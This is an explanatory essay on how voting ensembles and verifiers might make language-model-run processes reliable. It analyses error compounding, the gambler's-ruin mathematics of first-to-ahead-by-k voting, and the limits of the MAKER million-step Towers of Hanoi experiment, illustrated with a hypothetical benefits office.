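# Can verifiers and voting make organisational processes run by language models reliable?

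## Why do small error rates matter when language models run a process?

A large language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time by computing how likely each possible fragment is to come next. It computes these probabilities from its context, the text it has received, which can include instructions, documents and the model's own earlier output. Software usually picks each fragment at random according to these probabilities, so the model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

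Most people know language models as chatbots that answer one question at a time, but organisations also connect them to files, databases and other programs. A model can then read a letter, look up a record, fill in a field and pass the result to the next step. A process is an organisation's series of linked decisions or actions, such as those involved in deciding a benefit claim. A language model runs a process when its outputs settle those decisions or trigger those actions, while people set the rules and may review some of the results.

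To analyse such a process, we first divide it into steps. A step is the smallest unit of work given to one model call, which consists of one request and one response. The per-step success rate, written *p*, is the probability that one call gets one step right. A process can be more reliable than one would predict from *p* if something catches the mistakes. An ensemble is a set of calls, to the same model or different ones, whose outputs a program combines, usually by voting, which means taking the answer that most calls give. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed output, such as a program that checks a sum, a software test, another model or a human reviewer.

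In November 2025 a group at Cognizant AI Lab, part of an IT services company, used language models to solve a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake, by taking a vote on every move. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) suggest that the method could handle problems at the level of organisations and societies, and they give tax returns and social benefits as examples of work that needs such precision. They claim that a whole process can run with practically no errors if it is split into steps small enough that a model usually gets each one right, and every step is put to a vote. Existing models, even fairly small ones, may therefore be good enough to run large processes for organisations. Verifiers offer another way to reach this reliability wherever somebody can build a check.

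### How errors compound

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *t* steps all succeed with probability *p*^*t*. Meyerson and colleagues point out that a benchmark (a standard test for models) might count as solved at 99% accuracy, but a system that errs on 1% of steps should fail after about 100 steps of a million-step task. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 4 in 100,000.

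Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of a faultless run drops to some level *s*. The length is approximately ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the per-step success rate. For an even chance, a success rate of 99% allows 69 steps, 99.9% allows 693 and 99.99% allows 6,931. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times longer, even though the score on an ordinary test rises by less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues take this as a reason for optimism about larger models, since gains that look trivial on short tasks may matter a great deal on long ones. But an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake requires an error rate of no more than about seven in ten million.

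The formula assumes that *p* is constant throughout the process, that errors are independent, and that a single error makes the process fail. Whether a single error does this depends mostly on how the process is structured.

### Chains, separate cases and shared records

In a chain, each step builds on the one before, and any error ruins the result. Long calculations and the million-move puzzle are both chains. The formula applies directly to chains, and the only remedies are to make errors rarer or to catch them before the next step begins.

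Much administrative work consists of separate cases, so a mistake in one person's parking permit does not affect the next person's. The relevant measure is the share of cases with an error, which is the same for a hundred cases as for ten million. A larger caseload means errors affect more people, but it does not make the whole process fail.

Errors can also spread from one case to another through shared records. Suppose a model enters a wrong date of birth in a population register. Every later decision that uses that date, such as one about a pension or a school place, can go wrong even if the model handles that decision perfectly. Correcting one of those decisions doesn't correct the register, so the next one can go wrong too.

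An imaginary benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year. Each claim takes ten decisions, including whether the papers prove the claimant's identity, where the claimant lives, how much the household earns, and the amount and date of the first payment. A language model makes each decision and gets 99% of them right. The decisions within a claim form a chain, so the chance that all ten are right is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, and about 9,560 claims a year contain at least one error. The claims are separate cases, except where one adds to a record that another uses.

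| Decisions right | Claims free of error | Claims with an error, per year | Length of chain with an even chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | about 9,560 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | about 1,000 | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | about 100 | 6,931 steps |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | about 10 | 69,314 steps |

The figure of 9,560 assumes that errors are independent. The office makes a million decisions a year, so at 99% accuracy it gets about 10,000 wrong. If these errors are scattered at random, they affect 9,560 claims. If the same errors were concentrated ten to a claim, they would affect only 1,000. The average success rate therefore does not determine how many claimants are harmed, let alone how badly.

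The error rate an office should aim for depends on how much harm an uncorrected error does and how much work it takes to prevent or repair one, and these vary a lot from decision to decision. A year without a single error is not a sensible target. Even if each decision had a 99.9999% chance of being right, the office would have only a 37% chance of an error-free year. Some errors are harmless, like a misspelt street name that doesn't affect the payment. Others come to light because a claimant complains or a colleague notices that two figures disagree, and the office can then pay the difference or reopen the case. But a family that wrongly loses its rent money may not be able to wait for a correction, and someone who is overpaid has little reason to report it, so the office may never find out.

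Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this objection, granting that large real-world tasks might survive a few errors. They answer that researchers working on a puzzle that tolerates none have to deal with kinds of error they might otherwise overlook, and that some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate any. This is a fair defence of the puzzle as a test, but the benefits office still has to decide which of its 9,560 flawed claims it can accept, and find the others.

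### When the error rate is not constant

Most real work does not divide into steps of known difficulty, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant error rate based on task length instead. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps. Ord examined how often agents completed tasks of different lengths, using data from the research organisation METR, which measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. He proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work the task contains. If so, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and doubling the length squares the success rate. The agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

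Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% success rate on tasks about a third that long, or 19 minutes; the measured figure was 15 minutes. For a 99% success rate, the predicted task length is about one-seventieth of the half-life, which is less than a minute. Ord cautiously inferred that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He left open whether the pattern would hold outside this set of tasks.

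In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis in which a more flexible curve fitted the data better and implied that agents fail less often per minute the further they get into a task. If an agent's half-life stays the same, it must then do worse on short tasks than Ord first thought. At 99% reliability, which is where the benefits office starts, two curves that fit the data about equally well give maximum task lengths that differ by a factor of twenty. Ord called the lengths at that level "deeply uncertain".

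Even the decline in the hazard rate may be an illusion. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, high for hard tasks and low for easy ones, the rate will seem to fall when success is plotted against length for all the tasks together. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual two kinds of curve, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task. Running the same task twice gives more information. If the hazard rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed exactly as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, doubling the length of a task reduces success more than repeating it does, which suggests that the hazard rate rises.

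Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five most capable models suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the results suggested the same for nine of ten such models on the full set of tasks, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had been timed. The test also rests on assumptions that can't be checked with these data, such as that task difficulty varies by the same amount at every length. The data therefore don't establish whether agents become more or less error-prone as they work through a task, and Zhao concludes that answering this question requires experiments on the same task at several lengths.

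Sinha and colleagues ran a controlled experiment of roughly this kind, on a task simple enough to score step by step. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or prior knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so *p* was not constant.

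To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were nearly perfect, so the length of the conversation alone did not explain the errors. Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Because a model generates likely continuations of its context, it is more likely to make errors when the context is full of them. Larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen3 thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. Dropping old turns from the context also helped, but majority voting at each turn helped only marginally in a test on Gemma3 12B.

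That last result does not directly undermine the claim of Meyerson and colleagues, because each of their calls receives only the information its own step requires, so earlier mistakes do not build up in the context. A wrong value passed from one step to the next would still cause errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found this on a long counting task, where a corrupted count in the model's own history persisted until an outside statement of the correct count restored it. The model made no counting errors when such a statement preceded every message, but the effect of a single statement did not reliably last. The correct count came from an oracle, a source that is right by construction, which an office does not have. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with retries. It cites earlier work in which a second attempt went wrong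 more often when the failed one was still in the context, and observes that clearing the context also discards the diagnosis of what failed.

Error rates can also jump suddenly as a task gets longer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols in longer and longer sequences. The models counted exactly up to a limit, then abruptly began to guess, often giving round numbers such as 500 that were far from the true count. The limits varied widely between models, and extra written-out reasoning did little to raise them. If office work behaves at all like this, a 99% success rate on short files would not show that a model can handle long ones, which would be a good reason to keep steps small.

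However, agents repair some of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs, with two models proposing the labels and three researchers checking every one. The agents recovered unaided from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. If the model in the benefits office recovered as often as the agents on desktop tasks, and its repairs fully undid the errors, about 4,430 claims a year would still contain an error. That is about half the number without repairs, whereas a tenfold improvement in *p* would cut the number by about nine-tenths. Recovering from only some errors also seems to help little. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Harder tasks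 may account for part of the gap, but the pattern is close to what a chain would produce.

An error is harder to recover from once it is stored in a database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents just after they had stored a wrong value, edited the history and let another model take over. When the edit added a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value, 66% of the next few entries ended up right, compared with 51% under a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have stored the correct value, while the wrong one stayed in the data, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The researchers created these mismatches deliberately, but such mismatches also arise unprompted. In 393 of the 1,074 source runs in which an agent declared its task finished,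 the data held a wrong value that the agent's own log recorded as set. An office that clears a model's context between decisions may well avoid self-conditioning, but it still has to find the wrong income figure that an earlier decision left in the claimant's file. Until it does, every later claim that uses the file will start from that figure.

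## How does voting remove errors from a long process?

Voting can catch an error before the next step uses it. For example, a wrong income figure that appears in only one of three answers never reaches the claimant's file. Voting requires extra calls, but under favourable assumptions even a million-step process needs only a few per step.

### Majorities and the threshold at one half

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that explains why voting can work. Suppose a group chooses between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote, and each member independently picks the right one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the group's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. Adding members makes the group more likely to be wrong if *p* is below one half.

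Two voters added to a group with an odd number of members can change the result only if the majority is a single vote and both of them vote against it. If each vote is right with probability *p*, they turn a wrong result into a right one *p*/(1 − *p*) times as often as they do the reverse. They therefore correct more errors than they introduce only when *p* exceeds one half, which is where the threshold comes from. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the ratio is 99.

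The majority answer from three calls to such a model is wrong only if at least two of the calls are wrong, which happens about three times in 10,000. In the benefits office, taking the majority of three calls would cut wrong decisions from 10,000 a year to about 298.

A question put to a language model usually has more than two possible answers, so the right one can win a vote with less than half the votes. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, limits how often such a vote can fail. If there are *M* possible answers, and the right one leads every other by at least *θ* in expected vote share, a vote among *n* samples fails with probability at most (*M* − 1)·exp(−*nθ*²/2). For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time, the right answer will win almost every vote when enough samples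 are taken.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Condorcet's jury makes one decision, but a chain needs a right answer at every step. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), von Neumann studied this harder problem for computing machines whose parts each fail with a small probability *ε*. Without correction, errors accumulate until the output is unrelated to the input. For example, a memory circuit with a 1% chance of flipping its content in each cycle has only a 57% chance of holding the right value after 100 cycles, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

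Von Neumann's first remedy was to build each stage in triplicate and feed the three outputs into a part that passes on the majority. If each output is wrong with probability *η*, the result is wrong with probability *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³). Here 3*η*² − 2*η*³ is the error of a three-member jury, and *ε* is the probability that the part counting the votes fails, which is the same as for any other part. If *ε* is one sixth or more, repeated voting cannot stop the error from drifting towards one half. Below one sixth, the error can settle slightly above *ε*. However, von Neumann's full proof, which covers less convenient circuits, requires *ε* to be under 0.73%. The number of parts also roughly triples with each step, so a chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 of them.

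Von Neumann's more practical design replaces each wire with a bundle of thousands, and follows each operation with a stage that brings the wires in the bundle closer to all carrying the same value. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 10,000 wires malfunctions a few times in ten billion operations, and a bundle of 20,000 less than once in 10^18. The designer divides the error allowed for the whole calculation by the number of operations, and chooses a bundle large enough to keep each operation within that limit. Because the error falls steeply as the bundle grows, a far longer calculation needs only a slightly larger bundle.

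Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, explained why repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote would not have been enough to make a machine with unreliable parts reliable. The parts counting the votes would also be unreliable, so the machine would need votes on the votes, a problem he compared to asking "Who will watch the watchman". An ensemble of language models largely avoids this problem because an ordinary program counts the votes and hardly ever miscounts. The ensemble can therefore use a handful of calls where von Neumann needed thousands of wires.

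### A race between two answers

Meyerson and colleagues use first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting, in which the program samples answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. The number of calls therefore varies, whereas a majority vote fixes it in advance. No exact formula is known for this kind of vote when there are many possible answers, so they analyse what they take to be the worst case, where every wrong vote goes to the same answer.

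The right answer's lead then starts at zero. Each vote raises it by one with probability *p* or lowers it by one with probability 1 − *p*, and voting ends when the lead reaches *k* or −*k*. Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem, after a gambler who bets one coin at a time until he has won or lost a set amount.

A symmetry gives the chance that the right answer wins. Take *k* = 3 and a race that the right answer wins by four votes to one. Swapping every vote produces a race of the same length that the wrong answer wins by four to one. The original has probability *p*⁴(1 − *p*) and its mirror image *p*(1 − *p*)⁴, so the original is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. For a general *k*, the right answer is therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely to win as the wrong one. Since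 one of them must win eventually, the probability that the step comes out right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

At *p* = 0.99, each vote added to the required lead multiplies the odds of a right result by 99. A lead of one needs only a single call, which is wrong once in 100 times. With a lead of two, the result is wrong about once in 9,800 times, and with a lead of three, about once in 970,000.

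The pairing also shows that the length of a race is independent of which answer wins. *Increasing Gambler's Ruin duration and Brownian Motion exit times* (2023) proves this for every *p* and *k*. A win by ten votes to seven is just as trustworthy as a win by three to nil, as long as *p* is the same in both. In an office, *p* probably differs between decisions. A long race suggests that the model finds the decision hard, which would be a sensible reason to pass it to a person.

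First-to-ahead-by-*k* voting is also a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test takes observations one at a time and stops when the evidence favours one hypothesis over another by a fixed ratio. In voting, the hypotheses are the two candidate answers, and each vote shifts the odds between them by a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a lead of *k* votes corresponds to a fixed ratio. Among tests with the same error rates, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average, and Meyerson and colleagues give this as the motivation for their rule. At *p* = 0.99, voting until one answer leads by four takes about 4.1 calls per step and gives a wrong answer about once in 96 million steps. A majority vote over nine calls is about as reliable, but it takes about 5.1 calls even if it stops as soon as five answers agree.

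The two answers don't need the same lead. *Strategic Queues with Priority Classes* (2025) reproduces the textbook formula for a gambler who stops after winning one amount or losing a different one, and the same formula gives the error rates for a vote with unequal leads. Suppose the benefits office grants a claim at a lead of two votes but refuses one only at a lead of four. If the model is right 99% of the time on both kinds of claim, the office wrongly grants about one in 9,800 undeserving claims and wrongly refuses about one in 96 million deserving ones. An office that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than an overpayment could set its leads this way.

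### How large a lead a long process needs

If a process has *s* steps, all with the same success rate and with independent errors, the chance that every step comes out right is the one-step formula raised to the power *s*:

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

Aksu points out that a chain's chance of failure is at most the sum of its steps' chances of failure, whether or not the steps fail independently. At *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, each step has an error rate of about one in 96 million, so a chain of a million steps has at most a 1.04% chance of failure.

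The same sum shows how large *k* has to be. With *s* steps, the total risk is about *s* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*. For a 95% chance of a faultless run, this must be no more than about 0.051, which is −ln(0.95). Solving for *k* gives

*k* ≥ ln(*s*/0.051) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

rounded up to a whole number. The number of steps appears only inside a logarithm, because the risk grows in proportion to *s* but shrinks by a constant factor with every vote added to the lead. This is von Neumann's way of dividing up the permitted error, applied to model calls.

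For a million steps, the numerator is about 16.8. Dividing it by 6.9, 4.6 and 2.2, the logarithms of the odds at *p* = 0.999, 0.99 and 0.9, and rounding up gives leads of 3, 4 and 8. At *p* = 0.99, a lead of four is enough for up to 4.9 million steps, and a lead of five for up to 488 million. At this accuracy, a process a hundred times longer needs only about one more vote per step, whereas without voting it would need an error rate a hundred times lower.

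### What the votes cost

Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability *p* and lowers it by one with probability 1 − *p*, so the lead grows by an average of 2*p* − 1 per vote. The lead has to reach *k*, so a step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls. *Genome-Wide Epigenetic Modifications as a Shared Memory Consensus Problem* (2020) uses the same reasoning to calculate how long a gambler's game lasts. The exact figure is slightly lower because the wrong answer sometimes wins, but the difference is negligible at these error rates.

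| Success rate per call | Lead needed | Calls per step | Calls for a million steps | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 million | 99.9% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 million | 99.0% |
| 90% | 8 | 10.0 | 10 million | 97.7% |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 210 million | 96.1% |

The chances of finishing without an error exceed the 95% target because *k* has to be a whole number. Raising the model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% saves only about a quarter of the calls, so a model with ten times the error rate costs less overall if each call costs less than about three-quarters as much. This is the basis for the claim that fairly small models may be good enough. The argument fails near the threshold, where the average gain per vote is tiny. A model that is right 60% of the time can still complete the process in theory, but it needs 210 calls per step.

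A lead of three is enough for the benefits office, because it doesn't need a faultless year. At *p* = 0.99, the error rate per decision falls to about one in a million, so the office would decide about one claim a year wrongly instead of 9,560. It would make about 3.06 million calls instead of one million. That is only 2% more than a majority vote of three, which would leave 298 wrong decisions. The two rules differ only in the 3% of decisions where the first three answers disagree. A majority vote accepts two against one, whereas the race continues until one answer leads by three.

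So far each call has handled one step. Suppose instead that a call handles *m* steps, and that the program compares the complete sequences of answers. All *m* are right with probability *p*^*m*. The rival in the analysis by Meyerson and colleagues is one particular sequence with a single mistake, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*^(*m* − 1). The odds between the two are still *p*/(1 − *p*), so the vote is no less reliable for a given lead. But most calls may now produce some other sequence with a mistake in it, and these votes are wasted. For each useful vote the program must make 1/*p*^(*m* − 1) calls on average. If *c* is the cost of generating one step, the whole process costs about

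*c* × *s* × *k* / (*p*^(*m* − 1) × (2*p* − 1)),

which grows exponentially with *m*. At *p* = 0.99, giving ten steps to each call multiplies the cost by 1.1, giving it 100 steps multiplies it by 2.7, and giving it 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000. Longer calls mean fewer votes to win, so *k* can be slightly smaller, but this hardly offsets the increase.

This is a strong argument against handing a model a thousand steps at once, but a weak one for splitting a claim into its ten decisions, which saves under 10%. The formula also assumes that a call's cost is proportional to the number of steps it handles. Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, instead measure cost as the size of the model multiplied by the length of the text it processes. In their example of a program full of bugs, an agent that rereads every earlier version of the code for each bug does far more work than one that reads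 each function once. But in the benefits office, all ten decisions may depend on the same long letter. Ten separate calls would read it ten times, so splitting the claim could cost more than it saves. The better reason to split it may be that *p* tends to fall when a model works through several steps in one context, as Sinha and colleagues found in their addition task.

### What the calculation assumes

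For voting to work, the samples must err independently. Calling the same model again draws a new random answer but gives the model no new knowledge, and models often make the same mistakes. Von Neumann admitted that it would be more realistic to let failures depend on one another. He added random rearrangements of the wires to his design because a machine that fed errors back to the parts that had made them could keep repeating them.

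The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one at every step, and a high average success rate does not guarantee this. Suppose the office's 99% average includes 1,000 decisions a year on which the model is right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Without voting, it gets 600 of these wrong. If it votes until one answer leads by three, it gets about 771 wrong, because voting makes errors more common when the same wrong answer comes up more than half the time. Voting removes nearly all of the other 9,400 errors, but the office still ends the year with about 772 wrong decisions, compared with about one if the model had a 99% success rate on every decision. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long process fail, and suggest extending the theory to steps with different success rates.

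The program that counts the votes must tell which answers agree. This is easy for a date or an amount, but two letters explaining why a claim failed may give the same reason in different words. Meyerson and colleagues propose having a language model judge whether such answers are equivalent. That would bring back the problem of Shannon's watchman, because the vote counting would again be unreliable, and extra votes might not correct its mistakes.

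Finally, somebody must define the steps before the voting starts. Meyerson and colleagues take the steps as given and leave open how best to divide a task. Meyerson and Qiu similarly let their analysis assume an "oracle decomposition", which splits the problem without anyone having to explain how. A benefits office's rules list many of its decisions, but a claimant's letter may mention a separation or a second address that calls for a decision nobody listed. The models could then vote correctly on all ten listed decisions and the office would still pay the wrong amount.

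## What did the million-step experiment show?

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the correct moves are all known in advance. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take seven moves, and each further disk slightly more than doubles the number, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves, each starting from the position the previous one left.

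Researchers at Apple had made the puzzle a well-known example of what language models fail at. According to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own account of its experiment, the models in Apple's study solved small stacks perfectly but failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves. Meyerson and colleagues completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error using gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

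### One move per call

The system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate set of calls. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier moves. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. Each call returns a move and the resulting position. MAKER collects answers until one leads by three votes, then passes the winning move and position to the next set of calls.

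MAKER also discards answers that look confused, which the researchers call red-flagging. If an answer runs past 750 tokens (the fragments in which a model reads and writes text) or departs from the required format, the program discards it and asks for another. The remaining answers should be right more often, but the extra calls cost money. Discarding one answer in ten, for example, raises the bill by about 11%.

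The researchers measured *p* before paying for the full run. An ordinary program can work out the correct move at any step, so they could pick steps at random from the whole solution, give a model the correct starting position for each and count its mistakes. The error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew, which suggested that the millionth move would be no harder than the tenth. Small models without extended reasoning made about as few mistakes as more advanced reasoning models.

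They then estimated what each model would cost for a 95% chance of a faultless run. Among the commercial models, gpt-4.1-nano cost the least per token and o3-mini made the fewest mistakes, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost. A lead of three votes was enough at its error rate, as it is for any model that gets at most about one move in 275 wrong. The more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they made no mistakes, because even one call per move meant over a million calls. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the researchers found its hosting service less dependable.

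### Did the errors fall independently?

The estimates assume that a model which gets a move wrong once is no more likely to get it wrong again. To test this, the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. It never got the same move wrong twice.

This is encouraging, but the test could have detected only a strong dependence. At an error rate of about one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten mistakes. If each move that went wrong in the first run had a 20% chance of going wrong in the second, there would still be no repeats about 11% of the time. The sample also covered only 1% of the moves, so it would probably have missed a handful of exceptionally hard ones.

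The full run did contain such moves. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, the first two answers should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting with a program. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors.

Red-flagging did little for average accuracy. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time, but they were so rare that discarding them did not change the lead required. Red-flagging mainly helped by reducing repeated errors on the same move. The researchers think a model that becomes confused tends to stay confused, and that long or malformed answers are symptoms of this. In one published answer, the model overlooked that disk 2 lay underneath disk 1, so it found three legal moves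 where there should have been only one under the strategy. It kept going over the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. A clear answer for another move took 256 tokens.

Even with red-flagging, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The right answer can have received at most ten of them, so the model's success rate on this move was probably not much above one half, and may have been lower. MAKER lists the disks on each peg from the bottom up. In the wrong answers the researchers published, the model read one peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg, which was illegal because disk 2 was on top.

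MAKER compares positions as well as moves, which helped here. The two groups of wrong answers made the same move but recorded the resulting position differently, one with disk 13 at the top of the peg and the other with it at the bottom, so MAKER counted them as separate answers. If it had compared only the moves, the right answer would have led by at most two after 18 votes, and voting would have continued. A simple check for larger disks on top of smaller ones would have rejected both groups, but MAKER checked only that each of the 20 disks appeared exactly once.

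Nearly all the other moves were easy. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. The run would have had no errors even under a weaker rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes. One successful run is weak evidence of how often MAKER would succeed if repeated, but the votes on a million separate moves are good evidence that the method corrects occasional errors. They are also evidence that errors were not fully independent, and that one bad move in a million can nearly make the whole run fail.

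### What the researchers supplied

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which is coming up with ideas, plans and strategies, from execution, which is carrying them out. They put the strategy in the prompt so that they could study execution alone. Models often suggest this strategy themselves when asked, so withholding it might not have made the puzzle much harder, but they didn't test that.

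The puzzle also has a natural step, which is moving one disk from one peg to another. The position before each move contains everything the model needs to know. It is short, and it is correct as long as all the earlier votes were. Answers are easy to compare because two positions are either identical or different. The researchers could measure *p* without anyone solving the puzzle by hand.

The imaginary benefits office has rules, but they rarely cover every case. Its information comes from letters, forms and records that may be incomplete or contradict one another. The office would also have to estimate *p* by having experienced staff decide a sample of claims. If the model made one error in every 1,000 decisions, staff would need to check 10,000 decisions to see about ten errors. They would need a separate sample for each of the ten decisions in a claim, because a model that reads dates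 well may be poor at judging where somebody lives.

Cognizant accurately describes MAKER as "flawless execution of a known plan". In the same account, it also imagines millions of small agents working across hospitals, factories and government systems, and ends with a future of systems that "simply do not fail". The experiment can't support this broader vision because it didn't test how MAKER handles incomplete information or a plan that turns out to be wrong.

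### Objections and replies

Meyerson and colleagues used over three million model calls to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that a program of about ten lines solves perfectly in about a second, at almost no cost. They wanted to measure what models can do without such tools, and a puzzle with known answers let them count every error. This is a reasonable test of error correction, but it doesn't show that anyone should use the method for work that an ordinary program can do.

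Some of the benefits office's work is of that kind. Once the office knows a household's size and income, a program should calculate the payment using a formula. The office needs a language model to extract the size and income from letters and payslips, and the puzzle has no comparable step. The models could vote on these facts, and the program would then apply the formula correctly every time. A wrong fact would still produce a wrong payment, so the accuracy of payments would depend on how well voting works for reading documents, which the experiment did not measure.

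A more serious objection is that the parts of real work depend on one another in ways nobody can fully list beforehand. Suppose one call calculates a claimant's household income from payslips while another processes a letter saying that the partner has moved out. If the first call's input doesn't include the letter, its total will include the partner's wages. Every vote on that step may be unanimous, because all the calls have the same incomplete information. The office could give each call the whole file, but this costs more and brings back the long contexts that decomposition was meant to avoid. The office also sometimes has to revisit an earlier decision because of something it discovers later, whereas MAKER never has to undo a move.

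Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the method's range depends on whether important problems can be split up in this way, and whether anyone can find the split at reasonable cost. They note that everything a language model does already consists of elementary operations on a processor. They hope that problems can also be divided into steps that are larger than those operations but smaller than the whole problem, and that still use ordinary language. The observation about processors gives little support to this hope, because it doesn't show how to divide up a disputed benefit claim.

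They also see small steps as a safety advantage, because a call with little information and little ability to act is easier to audit and confine, and several independent calls have less opportunity to cooperate on something harmful. An office might well value this, particularly as the process would leave a record of every decision and the votes behind it. But the same lack of information is why a call misses the partner's departure.

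The researchers suggest rephrasing the prompt or adding random noise to it for steps that a model repeatedly gets wrong. This might have helped at move 10,241, where the model seems to have misread a particular arrangement of numbers. It would not help on a step the model doesn't understand, or one where the file lacks the necessary information.

The researchers also tried a version that finds its own steps. They tested it on multiplying large numbers, which is hard for language models without a calculator. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and other calls voted on which proposal to adopt. The system kept splitting the parts until it reached a fixed depth or could split them no further. It then solved the smallest parts and combined the answers, with a vote at each stage. All the calls used gpt-4.1-mini.

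With enough votes, the system solved every test problem that involved multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is better evidence than the puzzle provided that models can help to plan their own work, though the researchers call it preliminary. But multiplication has a well-known method and a single right answer. The 95% is also for problems with at most a few dozen parts, whereas in the puzzle it was the target for getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Meyerson and colleagues say that to extend the method to planning in general, they would also have to deal with an unknown number of steps and with answers that match only approximately.

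### Later work and business use

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the million-move run or a test of the method on a complete organisational process. Some later work develops parts of the idea. *EMS* (2026) describes asking models for their votes one at a time and stopping early, but only to match the accuracy of a full majority vote with fewer calls, on single questions with known answers.

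A theory by Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, comes closer to the problem of interdependent work. It represents a task as a set of claims linked by checks, each of which covers a few claims. In the simplest realistic case, a check passes only if all its claims are correct. A pass therefore confirms all of them, but a failure identifies the wrong claim only when the others have already been shown to be correct. Some claims may stay unresolved however many rounds of checking follow. The theory assumes that agents and checks can fail to answer but never give a wrong answer. It explicitly excludes confident mistakes and correlated failures, so it doesn't cover the wrong answers at move 10,241, which were both confident and correlated.

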